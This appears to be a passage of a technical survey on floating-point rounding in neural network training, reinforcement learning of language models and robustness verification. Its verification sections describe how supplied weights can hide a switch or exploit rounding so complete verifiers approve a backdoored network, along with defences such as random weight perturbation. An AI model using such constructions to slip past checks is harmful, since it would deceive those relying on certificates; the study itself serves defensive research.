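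Stochastic rounding needs no master copy. It randomly rounds a number x between neighbouring representable numbers a and b, going up to b with probability (x − a)/(b − a) and otherwise down to a, so the expected result is exactly x. For 1.001, the probability of rounding up to 1.0078 is 0.128. Each update therefore adds 0.001 on average, and after 1,000 updates the expected weight is 2.0, as in exact arithmetic, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 for a single run. Although the expected weight is correct when the updates are fixed, training as a whole may not match exact training on average, because the gradient usually depends on the weights non-linearly and the average of a non-linear function differs from the function of the average. For example, a weight that is 0 or 2 with equal probability has a mean of 1, but its cube has a mean of 4.

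### Rounding that biases the gradient

Updates are lost after the gradient has been computed, but rounding can also make the gradient itself wrong. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) explains a failure of this kind, which users of GPT-2 training code had reported for over two years. GPT-2 is an early language model built on attention, an operation in which each position in a text takes a weighted average of vectors from other positions. Flash attention computes the same average in blocks to save memory. When people trained GPT-2 with flash attention in bfloat16, the loss would fall normally for several thousand steps and then explode.

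Qiu and Yao trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on web text. They recorded the order of the data in a failing run and reused it in every later test, so that chance differences in the data could not explain the results. Using flash attention in the second layer alone was enough to cause the failure. Training also failed with a single block, so computing in blocks was not the cause. The backward pass needs a number, δ, for each position, which can be computed with either of two formulas that are equal in exact arithmetic. Training failed with the standard formula, which uses the attention output, but was stable with the other, which uses the attention weights. Computing the attention output in float32 also prevented the failure.

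The cause was a bias in rounding. To avoid overflow, attention subtracts the largest score in a row before it takes exponentials, so the largest exponential is exactly 1. When several scores tied for the largest, their terms in the weighted sum were plain bfloat16 numbers, and in some components these were mostly negative. Adding two such numbers with the same exponent gives a result one bit too long for the format, often at the midpoint between two bfloat16 numbers. The running total was in float32 and also held small remainders from other terms, which pushed the sum just past the midpoint, away from zero. It was therefore rounded away from zero, whereas the tie rule would have rounded exact midpoints up and down about equally often. In one example, the exact sum is −4.70399. The nearest bfloat16 numbers are −4.6875 and −4.71875, with a midpoint of −4.703125, so the sum rounds to −4.71875,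 an error of about −0.015.

Errors of this size are harmless if they cancel, but these were biased in the same direction. Each one also multiplied a matrix that changed little between steps, so the errors built up in the weights until training failed. Qiu and Yao fix this by subtracting a different number from the scores when the largest score occurs more than once, which keeps every exponential below 1. Subtracting a constant from all the scores doesn't change attention in exact arithmetic, so a proof over the real numbers applies equally to the failing program and the repaired one. The repaired version trained stably for 600,000 steps with each of two optimisers, and for 100,000 steps on a larger GPT-2. The evidence covers one type of failure in one family of models, and Qiu and Yao leave open whether the same holds for other architectures and 8-bit formats.

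### One set of weights, two sets of probabilities

Reinforcement learning of language models depends on an unbiasedness theorem much like Certigrad's. The model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each answer y a reward R(y), and the optimiser raises the probability of rewarded answers. If π(y) is the probability that the model writes y, the gradient of the expected reward is

∇J(θ) = E[R(y) ∇ log π(y)], with y drawn from π.

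For speed, one program (the inference engine) generates the answers and another (the training engine) computes the gradients. They use the same weights but round differently and add in different orders, so the inference engine draws answers from a distribution μ that differs slightly from the training engine's distribution, π. The average of R(y) ∇ log π(y) over answers from μ is in general not the gradient of the expected reward under either distribution. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each word fragment through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks a fragment goes through.

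Weighting each answer by π(y)/μ(y) would remove the bias. But for long answers this ratio varies so much that practitioners cap it or discard extreme cases, which brings some bias back.

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) blamed the mismatch on bfloat16 and replaced it with float16. This older 16-bit format stores ten significand bits instead of seven, so it rounds eight times more finely, but its largest number is only about 65,500. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, they selected 1,460 mathematics problems that it already solved in 20 to 80 per cent of attempts, so a sound training method should bring it close to 100 per cent. In bfloat16, the standard method GRPO peaked at 73 per cent in one software framework and 84 per cent in another, then collapsed. Only one corrected method stayed stable in bfloat16, and it reached 95 per cent,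 compared with 99 per cent for float16. Training in bfloat16 was also stable when the model wrote its answers in float32, but writing them took nearly three times as long.

A change of format affects every calculation, so this experiment alone doesn't prove that disagreement between the engines caused the collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a cleaner test. Its inference engine, VeXact, uses the same routines as the training engine and a fixed order of addition, so the two assign bit-for-bit identical probabilities. With an ordinary inference engine, a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model improved until step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact the reward rose to 0.753. In a smaller model, after the first updates with the ordinary engine, the probabilities of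 17.3 per cent of word fragments had moved in the opposite direction to the one their reward called for, compared with none with VeXact.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, dispute that the mismatch is just fixed numerical noise. In their runs, the mismatch grew as training became unstable, and cutting the step size from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ suppressed it. They also report that switching to float16 did not prevent collapse. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, describes the numerical part of the mismatch as roughly constant during training. These disagreements do not undermine the VeXact result, because that experiment changed only the arithmetic. The same arithmetic may be harmless when the steps are small enough. It remains unsettled whether float16 is a sufficient repair.

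### Derivatives at a kink

The derivative that software computes can also differ from the mathematical one before any rounding. A ReLU unit computes max(0, x), which has slope 0 for negative x, slope 1 for positive x, and no derivative at x = 0. Software has to return some number there, usually 0.

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. If the software uses a slope of c for ReLU at zero, the chain rule gives f a slope of 2c at zero, which is 0 instead of 1 when c = 0. Only c = 1/2 gives the correct slope for this formula. ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, but the chain rule gives it a slope of c² + c at zero, which is 3/4 when c = 1/2, so no value of c is right for both formulas.

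Exact zeros are common in deployed networks, although the usual defence is that a randomly chosen real number has probability zero of being exactly zero. A black pixel is often stored as 0, and a layer's biases often start at 0. If they do, a black image makes the input to every ReLU in that layer exactly 0, where ReLU isn't differentiable. Certigrad's theorem requires differentiability, so it doesn't apply at these points. Shahin leaves piecewise functions to future work.

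### TorchLean's choice of arithmetic

Certigrad has exact arithmetic for proofs and floating point for running, with no theorem to connect them. TorchLean narrows this gap by letting one definition of a network run under several kinds of arithmetic, each with its own basis for trust:

| Arithmetic | Use | Basis for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Exact real numbers | Theorems, including the one on differentiation | Proof |
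| Intervals | Bounds on a network's outputs | Proved rules, where available |
| Real numbers, rounded after each operation | Theorems about rounding error | Proof |
| Bit-by-bit model of float32 | Running a network under defined rules | Definition in Lean; agreement with hardware is a separate matter |
| Lean's built-in float32 | Fast running | Assumption or outside validation |
| Routines on graphics processors | Faster running | Declared contract |

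The differentiation theorem of George and colleagues covers any graph G built from operations whose own derivative rules are correct:

backprop(G, x, v) = (DG(x))ᵀ v,

where DG(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of G's outputs at input x, and v gives the weight of each output. For a network with a single loss as output, v is 1 and the result is the gradient. Unlike Certigrad's theorem, this one involves no random draws. At a ReLU's kink, a separate version of the theorem applies only under explicit side conditions, and the program follows a fixed convention.

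This too is a theorem about real numbers. TorchLean adds a proof that the bit-by-bit model of float32 agrees with the rounded real numbers for the core operations, as long as nothing overflows or produces an invalid result. This proof and the lemmas that bound how rounding errors combine provide tools for the step that Certigrad omitted.

Running a network in the bit-by-bit model is slow. In one workflow that trains a controller and searches for inputs that break its safety conditions, a stage that took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch took about 1,212 seconds in the bit-by-bit model, roughly 80,000 times as long. Large models therefore need the graphics processor. For each routine that runs there, TorchLean specifies what it should compute and under which conditions, such as number format and order of addition. If the routine's agreement with that specification has been tested but not proved,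 TorchLean records it as an assumption. TorchLean also proves that flash attention equals ordinary attention at the level of the specification, but this proof doesn't cover rounding, where Qiu and Yao found their failure.

### Convergence theorems that include rounding

The descent lemma can be extended to gradients with errors. Suppose the computed gradient differs from the true one by a vector no longer than ε, the curvature along each step is at most β, and the step size η is at most 1/β. Then

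J(θₖ₊₁) ≤ J(θₖ) − (η/2)‖∇J(θₖ)‖² + (η/2)ε².

The loss must fall whenever the true gradient is longer than ε. Summing over K steps, as before, bounds the smallest squared gradient norm by 2(J(θ₀) − J_min)/(Kη) + ε². The ε² term does not shrink with more training, so the theorem guarantees only that training reaches a point where the gradient is not much longer than ε.

Rounding the stored weights also acts as a gradient error. If it moves the weights by at most ρ after each step, the equivalent gradient error is at most ρ/η, where η is the step size. For a single bfloat16 weight between 1 and 2, ρ is about 0.0039, so at a step size of 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing once the gradient is below 3.9. This agrees with the lost updates, where a gradient of length 1 gives a step of 0.001, which rounding erases. Keeping a float32 master copy lowers the threshold to about 0.00006. Smaller steps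 protect against high curvature but raise the threshold, because rounding is then larger relative to each step.

With stochastic rounding, the errors average to zero, and the term ρ²/η² in the bound on the squared gradient norm becomes βρ²/η. For β = 1, the floor drops from 3.9 to about 0.12, but the guarantee now applies to an average over the random roundings.

These theorems need strong assumptions. The bound on curvature must hold throughout the run, and η must be at most 1/β. That is half the classical limit, but ordinary full-batch training often settles at the classical limit. No number may overflow. The bound ε must hold at every step, which requires an error analysis of the entire backward pass. In bfloat16, the general bound is already useless for a single long sum. The improved result for stochastic rounding also needs errors that average to zero, so it would not have applied to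 the attention failure, where the machine rounded to nearest and the errors kept the same sign.

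## Robustness certificates refuted by rounding

Rounding can make a robustness certificate false only if it happens after training. The deployed network rounds when it computes its scores, and the program that issues the certificate rounds in its own calculations. A certifier that uses exact arithmetic removes only the second source of error.

### Two ways to certify

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and two scores:

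h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), A = h₁ + h₂, B = h₁.

At the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1, so A = 2, B = 1 and the network answers A.

Interval propagation replaces every number with a range that must contain it and carries the ranges through the layers. If each input can move by up to 0.1, then x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [−0.1, 0.1]. Both hidden units then lie in [0.8, 1.2], A in [1.6, 2.4] and B in [0.8, 1.2]. The ranges for A and B do not overlap, so A wins everywhere in this region. If each input can move by up to 0.3, A lies in [0.8, 3.2] and B in [0.4, 1.6]. These ranges overlap, so the method proves nothing. A still always wins, because A − B = h₂ and h₂ is at least 0.4. The method misses this because it treats h₁ as if it could have different values in A and B at the same time. In a deep network, the excess width this adds to the ranges multiplies from layer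 to layer. Better tools keep a formula for each unit instead of a range, or split the region into pieces, but both take more time.

The other method is the margin check, which compares the winning score's lead with L·ε. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) derives L layer by layer. Multiplying by a matrix W stretches the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of ‖W‖, the spectral norm of W. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The product of the hidden layers' norms therefore limits how far the last hidden layer's output can move per unit of input change. Multiplying this product by the length of the difference between the two competing scores' weight rows gives L.

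In the small network, the first matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and stretches every vector by √2. The rows for A and B are (1, 1) and (1, 0), and their difference (0, 1) has length 1, so L = √2 ≈ 1.414. The margin at (1, 0) is 1, so the check passes for every ε below 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. No larger bound is possible here, because the scores tie at (0.5, 0.5), which is exactly 1/√2 from (1, 0). For deep networks the product of norms usually overstates the true sensitivity by a lot, but once L is known, the check takes very little computation per image.

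Both methods can fail to certify a robust input, whereas a complete verifier always either proves the property or produces a counterexample. MIPVerify, the complete verifier in the earliest attacks, turns the network into linear constraints plus a binary variable for each ReLU that could be either on or off, and passes the problem to a commercial optimisation solver.

### Attacks on a complete verifier

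A complete verifier leaves no margin for rounding error, because it certifies right up to the point where the answer changes. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited this in two small image networks whose weights were trained normally and left unchanged. They took an image that MIPVerify had certified and darkened it until a further change of at most 10⁻⁷ in the brightness factor would have changed the verifier's result. They then used the verifier to find the image in the permitted region that the network came closest to misclassifying, and added random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that image until the running network misclassified it.

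They tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs, with five ways of computing a convolution on ordinary processors and graphics chips. Of the 320 attempts, 82 produced an image that refuted a certificate. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82. In 18 cases, the verifier's own near-miss was a counterexample before the random search began.

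These failures show that the verifier's results don't match the running network's behavior. The rounding error could be in either one, because MIPVerify's solver also uses floating-point arithmetic.

Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier that bounds each layer. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, so its conservative bounds prevented false certificates. To make it issue one, they had to build a network themselves. One unit in that network has a bias that makes its largest possible input exactly zero, so in exact arithmetic it never switches on. The competing score is a constant 10⁻⁷. When the network runs, rounding pushes the unit's output above 10⁻⁷ for some inputs and changes the network's answer. Multiplying the scores by 10⁷ afterwards brings them to an ordinary size.

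Jia and Rinard reject the idea of allowing for rounding error by verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nobody has proved that the error is smaller than this margin, and whoever supplies the weights can enlarge the error at will.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, attacked the verifier's own arithmetic. Their network contains a unit that computes ω − ω + 1 for some inputs, with ω as large as 10¹⁷. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1, which is correct. The solver may use a different order. If it computes ω + 1 − ω, the 1 is lost to rounding, even in float64, and the unit appears to be off. MIPVerify then approves a network whose real-valued model violates the property, so it is unsound even for exact arithmetic. Three solvers made this error at every setting of the simple network that the researchers tried.

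Zombori and colleagues used the unit as a hidden switch in a digit classifier. When the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to its answer, so it classifies a 3 as a 4. That pixel is 0 in every image of the data set, so ordinary tests never trigger the switch. Changing any test image within the permitted 0.1 can trigger it, so a correct verifier would report that 100 per cent of test images are open to attack. MIPVerify reported 4.38 per cent, the same as for the clean network. A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to notice, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers as a product of ordinary-looking weights, and the attack still nearly always worked.

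Zombori and colleagues also found a defence: randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. Test accuracy stayed at 98.11 per cent, but the two huge terms no longer cancelled. In about half of the networks changed this way, the switch stays off permanently. In one where it still worked, MIPVerify now exposed it on 98.3 per cent of test images. The defence was designed for one attack, and they expect that other attacks are possible.

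### False certificates from an exact certifier

One answer to these attacks is a certifier that is proved correct and avoids rounding. Tobler and colleagues wrote one in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It calculates with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers.

They found three flaws in an earlier Lipschitz certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson. In an ordinary digit network, they repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. A bug then made the certifier compute an L that was far too small. It certified almost every test digit at a radius of 1.58, and they found counterexamples for 8,682 of them. Another bug made it certify any input for which all ten scores were equal. The third flaw was caused by rounding, which made the certifier compute an L of 0 for networks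 with very small weights.

The new certifier excludes all three, but Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain. Their theorem applies to a network that runs in exact arithmetic. Murray, a co-author, later tested whether this matters. It might not, because L overestimates the network's sensitivity and the excess might cover the rounding errors.

A robustness certificate does not always hold for the network as run in floating point. Murray started from test images, crossed to a neighbouring class, and then narrowed down the boundary between the classes. On each of three ordinarily trained networks, the search stopped after finding 30 pairs of inputs x and x′ such that the certifier certifies x at some radius, x′ lies within that radius, and the float32 network classifies the two differently. Exact arithmetic confirmed every pair. However, the radii ranged only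 from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. They depend on the number format, and were between about 0.0004 and 0.009 in float16 and at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in float64.

The search refuted no certificates for real test images at the standard radii, which are the cases a user of the certifier would ask about. These radii are 0.3 for the handwritten digits, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. A certificate can fail only if the rounding errors at x and x′ together exceed the spare margin at x plus the amount by which L·ε overstates the real change. The errors in these networks are far too small for that, so the certificates are probably true in practice, but the certifier never checks that the errors are small enough.

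Murray then changed the weights to make the rounding errors large. In the digit network, this added 1,000,000 to every unit of the last hidden layer and subtracted the matching amounts from the ten scores. In exact arithmetic the two shifts cancel, apart from a small effect of the ReLUs. A bias also shifts values by the same amount for every input, so it does not affect L.

Rounding in float32 can change which of two scores is higher. Suppose score A equals one hidden unit with the value 0.34, and score B is half of another with the value 0.66, so B = 0.33 and A is higher. The calculation adds 1,000,000 to each hidden unit, then subtracts the effect of that addition from each score. Near 1,000,000, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,000.34 rounds to 1,000,000.3125 and 1,000,000.66 rounds to 1,000,000.6875. Subtracting 1,000,000 from the first gives A = 0.3125. Halving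 the second and subtracting 500,000 gives B = 0.34375, so B is now higher. Both subtractions are exact, so the error comes from the earlier rounding, which was tiny compared with a million but not compared with 0.34. A real score adds over a hundred such terms and can round again at each addition.

The change multiplied the gap between real and computed scores by about a million. Accuracy on the digits fell only slightly, from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The 24 refutations mentioned earlier are 0.25 per cent of the 9,549 digit certificates. With offsets of three and four million, the search refuted 204 certificates for Fashion MNIST (2.5 per cent) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9 per cent). All these counterexamples are ordinary 8-bit images at the standard radii.

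### Adding the rounding error to the check

A larger L cannot fix this, because rounding makes a network's output jump. Two inputs on either side of a jump can be as close together as the number format allows, so no useful constant limits the ratio of output change to input change. Murray therefore keeps the L of the real-valued model and bounds the effect of rounding separately. This bound must hold for every input within ε of x, since an attacker may choose any of them.

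The rounding model fails when a number becomes too large for the format, so the procedure begins by excluding overflow. For a ReLU network, no input in the region can give layer ℓ an output longer than

rₗ = ‖Wₗ‖ rₗ₋₁ + ‖bₗ‖, starting from r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε,

where bₗ is the list of the layer's biases. This limit, plus an allowance for the rounding in earlier layers, bounds every product and sum in the next layer. If the bound is below the largest float32 number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, nothing overflows there.

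Once a layer has passed, the procedure bounds how far its computed output can lie from the exact one. Call this bound Dₗ. The input involves no rounding, so D₀ = 0, and apart from tiny terms for results near zero,

Dₗ = (‖Wₗ‖ + κ‖|Wₗ|‖) Dₗ₋₁ + κ‖|Wₗ|‖ rₗ₋₁ + u‖bₗ‖.

Here |Wₗ| is Wₗ with each entry replaced by its absolute value, u is the unit roundoff, and κ is roughly (n + 1)u for a layer with n inputs. The term with Dₗ₋₁ carries earlier errors forward, and the other two add the layer's own rounding. The overflow check for the next layer uses Dₗ, so the two calculations proceed together, one layer at a time.

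At the last layer, a similar formula turns these bounds into a bound E on the error in the margin. The new check is

computed margin − L·ε − (E at x + E over the region) > 0.

E appears twice because the argument converts the computed margin to the exact margin at x, and later converts the exact margin back to the computed margin at x′. Between these two steps, it uses L to get from the exact margin at x to the exact margin at x′.

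In the small network from the beginning of this section, the margin is 1 and L·ε is 0.424 for ε = 0.3. In float32, the two error terms total about 0.000002, so the check passes easily. Adding 1,000,000 to both hidden units and subtracting 2,000,000 from A and 1,000,000 from B leaves L and the exact margins near (1, 0) unchanged. But the error terms then total about 1.66, so the check correctly fails.

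The certifier's own arithmetic also has to be sound. The hardest part is finding an upper bound on each ‖W‖. The usual method, power iteration, approaches the norm from below, so it can make L too small. Gram iteration approaches it from above. It replaces W with WᵀW, which squares the norm, and repeats this several times. It then takes the square root of the sum of all squared entries and undoes the earlier squaring with further roots. For the small network's first matrix, whose true norm is 1.414, the bound falls from 2 to 1.68 and then to 1.54. Tobler and colleagues ran Gram iteration in exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 network's first layer. Murray runs it in float64, adds a proved bound on the rounding error at every step, and needs 19.5 seconds for the whole network.

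### What soundness costs

The repaired certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it certified nothing at the standard radii on the three manipulated networks. However, it also rejects some images that the exact check accepts. Running the same network in float64 before deployment, and measuring the actual size of its hidden values and rounding errors, can recover part of this loss. The table gives the percentage of test images certified at float32. HIGGS is a particle physics task, and the EMNIST sets contain handwritten letters and digits.

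| Test set | Exact check | Rounding included | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The CIFAR-10 network loses the most because its inputs are large relative to the radius ε. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while the margin that the exact check requires grows with ε. The norm of a CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times its radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class images. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the 62-class network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point.

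Few other verifiers allow for rounding in networks of this size. Murray compared the certifier with GPUPoly, the GPU version of ERAN, a tool from ETH Zürich that keeps a formula for each unit. At float64, neither tool lost any certificates by allowing for rounding. At float32, the original GPUPoly certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks, largely because its own calculations then also run in float32. Murray therefore modified it to calculate in float64 while allowing for float32 rounding in the network's multiplications. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool certifies.

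| Test set | Lipschitz, exact | Lipschitz, float32 | GPUPoly, exact | Modified GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

GPUPoly adds an error term to every product in its analysis, and these terms grow with the network's depth and width. The Lipschitz check adds only a single total error term to the margin. It is also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while GPUPoly takes 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics card.

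The modified GPUPoly has two advantages in this comparison. It leaves out most of the float32 error in additions, which makes it unsound, and it certifies a smaller region around each image. But all five networks came from a training method that rewards a small L, which favours the Lipschitz check. The tables therefore support a claim only about networks trained for this kind of certification, and the tools might rank differently on other networks. A tool claimed to be sound for floating-point arithmetic can also be wrong. In a preliminary test by Zombori and colleagues, ERAN combined with an optimisation solver wrongly approved 33 of 980 images on the network with the hidden switch.

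The new certificates depend on ten standard facts about matrix norms, which the Rocq proofs take as axioms. Murray used generative AI to develop the proofs and the Python certifier, which has not been proved correct. Rocq checks a proof regardless of who wrote it, but only Murray's own review supports the axioms and the claim that the definitions mean what they are intended to mean. The theory also requires activations that add no rounding, such as ReLU, and doesn't yet cover merged operations or the special arithmetic of many accelerators. The certifier approves no images at float16.

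### Whether this can reach large language models

Some critics of formal verification think the approach fails for the models that matter most. They argue that for a language model with hundreds of billions of 8-bit weights, worst-case bounds grow until they permit any output. One must then assume that rounding errors behave like random noise, not like errors chosen by an adversary. They add that the worst case is probably dangerous, because an adversary who could choose every rounding error in such a model could steer it.

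The arithmetic supports the first part of this. Suppose each of 100 layers can enlarge an error by a factor of 1.2. A single float32 rounding error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ at the start could then grow to about 5 by the end, which is larger than most margins. Real errors partly cancel, but a worst-case bound cannot assume that they do. Murray found the same tendency on a small scale. Widening the hidden layers of the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 units raised the loss of certificates from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, although the float64 measurements reduced it to 1.4 points or less. The largest of these networks has about four million weights.

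Tools that analyse the program itself, operation by operation, are further behind. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight software verifiers on 912 problems about neural network code, with networks of up to 170,000 weights. ESBMC, in its best configuration, solved 162 without error and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 375, but also gave 69 wrong ones. PeSCo declared up to 27 false properties true.

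However, Lipschitz certification that assumes exact arithmetic has reached image models with a billion weights, so size alone is not the obstacle. For the networks in Murray's tests, running in float64 eliminated the loss caused by rounding, so a number format that takes more memory and computation can restore a guarantee. Jia and Rinard suggest removing rounding error altogether by restricting all weights and unit values to multiples of fixed step sizes. If every exact sum is a multiple of 0.01 and the machine's error is below 0.005, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact sum. The verifier and the machine then compute the same function. Such networks are difficult to train well and to verify at scale.

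Advocates of provable safety instead propose proving properties of a small program that the large model writes, and leaving the large model unverified. This avoids the worst-case bounds, but critics doubt that systems restricted to provable actions could compete with unrestricted ones.

The critics are right that no current method gives a useful worst-case bound on rounding error for language models. The assumption they fall back on is reasonable when the people who trained the model are trustworthy, and there is modest evidence for it, since no ordinary certificate has been refuted at a standard radius. It is not reasonable when the weights come from a stranger, who may have designed them to exploit rounding. The offsets of a million and the hidden switch both did this, and accuracy tests would have caught neither. A buyer can make the assumption safer by adding small random changes to the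 weights after delivery, as Zombori and colleagues did, and verifying the altered network. An attacker who relies on two huge numbers cancelling exactly cannot plan for these changes.

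## One network, different machines, different behaviour

Any certificate that accounts for rounding depends on assumptions about the machine that runs the network. Szász and colleagues studied what happens to verification when that machine is unknown.

They call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the real-valued model f(x; θ), and practically sound if it correctly bounds every output in r(x; θ, E), the set that the deployed network can give in environment E. Here each output lists the leads of the right class over the others. A theoretically sound verifier proves that

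f(x; θ) ≥ 0 for every x within ε of the chosen image.

A practically sound one proves that

z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x; θ, E), for every such x that the number format can hold.

Neither statement implies the other, because rounding can make a positive lead negative or turn a slightly negative lead into a tie, which counts as a pass.

### Bounds and the order of addition

Adding the same float32 numbers in a different order can change the result. Just above 16,777,216, neighbouring float32 numbers are 2 apart. Adding 1 and 1 first, then 16,777,216, gives the exact result, 16,777,218. Starting with 16,777,216 and adding 1 twice gives 16,777,216, because rounding removes each 1 in turn.

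Interval propagation performs the same additions on a lower and an upper bound, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. If it starts with the large number, its range runs from 16,777,216 to 16,777,220 and contains both results. If it adds the two ones first, every step is exact and the range is the single number 16,777,218, so a machine that starts with the large number produces a result outside the range.

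Szász and colleagues prove that an interval computed by adding terms in a given order always contains both the exact sum and the machine's result for that order. This is because rounding outwards at each step encloses whatever the machine's own rounding gives. The bounds are therefore sound if the verifier adds in the same order as the machine. But if the machine may use any order, there are always inputs and an order for which its result falls outside the interval. This is true for every rounding mode of IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic.

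A verifier could avoid the problem by finding the order that gives the lowest result and using it for the lower bound. In the example, that order adds the largest number first. But with 16,777,216 and three copies of 1.25, adding the largest number first rounds each addition up by 0.75 and gives 16,777,222, while adding the smallest first gives 16,777,220. Neither sorting rule therefore gives the lowest result for both sums. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, which would mean that a fast method for all cases is unlikely to exist. Kao and Wang proved in 2000 that a very similar problem, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error, is NP-hard.

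More elaborate verifiers have the same weakness. Those that keep a formula for each unit use plain intervals when they only add constants. DeepZ, a verifier from the ERAN family, widens every interval to allow for rounding, but the allowance can be too small. When it adds nine ones and then 16,777,216, the lower end of its interval is about 16,777,220. A machine that starts with the large number gets 16,777,216, which is below that interval.

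The proofs in *No Soundness in the Real World* show less than its title suggests. They show that following one arbitrary order is not enough, but a verifier could instead bound all orders at once, as the error bound in Murray's certifier does. For 1, 1 and 16,777,216, that bound allows an error of about 3 in either direction, which covers every order. The drawback is that some certificates are lost, as Murray measured.

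### A digit network that depended on its environment

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered a standard network for handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the computing environment and not on the image. They made five versions, two of which depended on the precision of the arithmetic. One classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit, and the other did the reverse. The remaining three depended on the order of addition. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the easiest of these three to detect, on one computer with two software libraries.

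| Images per batch | PyTorch, main processor | PyTorch, graphics chip | Flux, main processor | Flux, graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 98.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 98.11 | 0.11 | 98.11 |

In PyTorch on the GPU, processing images in batches of ten instead of one at a time turned a useless classifier into a good one, so tests that used only batches of ten would have missed the problem.

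Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier would certify none of them. Every configuration failed the precision test, and MIPVerify certified 97 images, as many as for the unaltered network. All ten configurations detected the easiest ordering network, four detected the middle one, and none detected the hardest. The four that detected the middle network were all from the ERAN family. Szász and colleagues attribute their success to luck, because wider intervals or a different order of operations inside the verifier may have happened to cover the bad output.

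The hardest network misbehaved in none of the eight environments, so a user with one of those setups would have received a certificate that was true in practice. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list every order a complex environment might use, so a verifier should account for all of them. That requirement is right for a certificate meant to hold on any machine, but too strict for one that names a single machine and holds there. Szász and colleagues also concede that the huge weights in their networks are easy to spot and that their motivation was theoretical. An attack would need a supplier who chooses the weights and knows how the customer will run them.

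### Language models without an attacker

Order and precision also matter without tampering. An image classifier makes one decision per image, usually with a large margin, but a language model makes hundreds or thousands of decisions per answer. At each step it scores every token (a word or word fragment). With greedy decoding (temperature zero), the program always picks the highest-scoring token. That token joins the input for the next step, so one changed choice can alter everything after it.

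Even with greedy decoding, a language model's answer to a prompt can depend on other people's requests. A server processes several requests together, and the size of the batch determines the shapes of the matrices it multiplies. The software picks a routine, called a kernel, to suit each shape, and different kernels add in different orders. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified varying load, and hence batch size, as the main reason nearly all language-model services are non-deterministic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation.

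Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models of 7 or 8 billion weights on twelve setups, combining two types of GPU (graphics chip), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model in bfloat16, over 90 per cent of answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems differed between setups, compared with 2.2 per cent in float32. At one point where two runs diverged, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in the first run. In the second run, "have" had a probability of 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent.

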